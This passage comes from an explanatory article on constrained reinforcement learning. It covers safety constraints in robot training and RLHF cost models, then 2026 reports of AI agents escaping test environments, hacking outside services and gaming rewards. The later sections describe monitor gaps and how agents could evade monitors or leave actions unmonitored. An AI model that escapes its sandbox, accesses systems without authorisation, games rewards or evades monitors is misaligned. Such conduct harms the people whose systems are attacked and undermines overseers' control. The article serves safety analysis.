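where $V$ is the expected total cost, $\alpha$ sets how quickly a violation must shrink, and $\beta$ penalises large steps. If PPO's update passes, the algorithm uses it unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for the closest change that passes.

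In theory, a policy that starts out safe stays close to the limit throughout training with high probability, and an unsafe one approaches it. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of the assumptions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. With the humanoid's settings, each update is guaranteed to remove only 0.001% of a violation, which adds up to about 6% over the 6,000 or so updates of a squatting run. The theorem also requires enough episodes per update to estimate the gradient. For the squatting network, which has over 160,000 parameters, that means about 590 million episodes before each update, assuming an allowed error of 0.1, a 1% chance of failure per update and gradient samples no larger than 1. The experiment ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each per update.

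Over five seeds in simulation, RSGF-RL violated the walking constraints much less often than PPO and eventually earned similar rewards. In squatting, it was safer than PPO-Lag with almost the same performance, and better than CPO in both safety and performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty was right, but the right penalty varied widely between tasks. In drone flight, RSGF-RL kept a low violation rate throughout training.

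Mestres and colleagues plot the share of simulated episodes with a violation but don't state the figures. They report that the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, without giving the number of flights or violations. This shows that the policies can work on real machines, but whether they meet their limits there remains untested. By the earlier formula for clean records, 29 independent ten-second episodes without a violation would support the humanoid's 10% limit, and 59 would support the drone's 5% limit. Those tests would take about five minutes per policy for the humanoid and ten for the drone.

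Even a policy that meets its limit may not be safe enough for everyday use. If a humanoid is allowed a 10% chance of a violation in each ten-second episode, it could be unsafe in 36 episodes an hour. A violation in this case may only mean that the robot held its body too low, but the same limit on falls would be useless.

### A cost model for language

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model is the policy, each word or word fragment is an action, and one response to a prompt is an episode. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, one score must reflect two aims that may conflict.

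*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, separates them by adding a cost model that scores harmfulness. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d,$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The cost model gives its score only at the end of the response, so every earlier step costs zero. A moving average of recent scores drives a multiplier, as in PPO-Lag. Another term keeps the model's behaviour close to that of the original model.

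These costs differ from hazard steps in one important way, because they can be negative. The cost model learns from human judgements of whether a response is safe and which of two responses is more harmful. In the version that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe, the probability that people label a response unsafe is

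$$\frac{e^{C}}{1 + e^{C}}.$$

A cost of 0 means an even chance, a cost of 5 means 99.3%, and a cost of −10 means about one in 22,000. A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

Because costs can be negative, a budget of zero no longer rules out unsafe responses. The negative costs of safe responses can offset the positive costs of unsafe ones, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". In their two-prompt example, the first response has a cost of −10 and the second, which is unsafe, has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero. If every safe response had a cost of −10 and every unsafe one had a cost of 5, the model could answer two thirds of prompts unsafely and still meet the limit.

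The credit also has little to do with safety. Lowering one response's cost from −5 to −10 cuts its chance of being labelled unsafe from 0.7% to almost nothing. In the average cost, this offsets raising another response from 0 to 5, which increases the second response's chance of being labelled unsafe from 50% to 99.3%.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint was already met and gave no incentive to change the unsafe responses.

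### Penalising each unsafe response

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the average cost with the average positive cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; C(x,y))\big].$$

This is positive violation applied to responses, and in the two-prompt example it is 2.5.

In each training round, the program uses cost to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. It trains the model on reward alone for safe responses, and on reward minus the multiplier times cost, all divided by one plus the multiplier, for unsafe ones. Making a safe response even more cautious therefore adds nothing to its training score, which should make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests.

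The method reduced unsafe responses in the experiment where the average constraint had not. The results were consistent for another model, whose average cost was close to zero. Peng and colleagues also report better overall results than strong rival methods on two fairly small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B.

They prove that the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, but the proof lets the multiplier grow without limit. In real training the multiplier is finite, so some violations can remain. They describe finding a perfectly safe model as extremely hard, if not impossible. RePO also relies on the cost model scoring individual responses correctly. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an ordinary average, but in the rectified average nothing offsets the penalty added when the cost model wrongly scores a safe response as unsafe.

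Many newer methods keep the average constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, with the multiplier update

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k \exp\big(\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $J_C$ is the average cost relative to the limit. The multiplier can never reach zero, but it reacts slowly when it is small. At a tenth of its former size, it grows about a hundredth as fast in response to the same violation. A long safe period could therefore leave the learner slow to respond when harmful answers return. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier.

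Other methods change what the constraint limits. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two. HC-RLHF, from 2025, aims for a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, so an unsafe model is less likely to pass because of a lucky sample of responses. RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs using a dominance condition. Such a condition usually requires the share of responses above any given cost to be no larger than in a reference distribution, so very safe answers can't make up for very harmful ones. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text.

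Safe RLHF applies its constraint to single responses. But an AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, including running code or connecting to other computers, and a sequence of actions that looks harmless can end in serious harm.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused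 training again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These company accounts describe isolated computing environments, monitoring, changes to training and pauses, but no cumulative cost budget.

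Both companies also train models to avoid harmful behaviour. OpenAI, for example, says it is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe actions. This approach is closer to a penalty in the reward than to a limit on total cost.

### Costs that are hard to measure

Enforcing a safety budget requires measuring harm as it accumulates. In a simulator, developers can check directly whether the robot is inside a hazard, but for an AI agent they have to infer harm from records of what it did. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A running count of harm would have missed any of those incidents that monitors didn't catch at the time.

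Tests before release can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In a September follow-up, Anthropic says that its audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

People can also overrule a correct measurement. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

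If training penalises an agent whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the agent can lower its measured cost either by behaving well or by evading the monitor. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. The simulated robot, by contrast, can't hide from the program that calculates its cost.

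### Events too severe to average

A budget of 25 steps makes sense because one step inside a hazard is much like another. There is no comparable unit for measuring the harm of breaking into another company's computers. If a designer gave each break-in a cost of one million and kept the budget at 25, the constraint on average cost would allow one break-in per 40,000 tasks, but that cost would be arbitrary.

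Even a low rate per task can produce a high total. Anthropic notes that developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. A behaviour that appears in one in 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 runs. For harms like this, the total over all training and testing matters more than the average per episode.

The companies' safeguards instead resemble a budget of zero for certain actions. Anthropic's classifier for internal evaluations blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is similar to the shields described earlier, but it has to recognise dangerous behaviour without a known cost for each action. OpenAI's research monitoring can act later, as the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless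 they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could do a lot of damage in that hour. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### Few chances to repeat a run

The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat 59 times, so most of the evidence comes from repeated tests of one finished model. After the July incident, OpenAI built tests that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests. The newer Astra never did, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran. Even if Astra made no attempts in 100 independent tests, its failure rate could still be 3%.

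To look for a cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that flawed rewards can lead to dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic describes only one such model, so it is unclear how much the outcome would vary between runs.

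Developers can undo some of what a model learns. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after the model began to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved version. If the model had broken into a real system during those three days, restoring the earlier version would not have undone the break-in.
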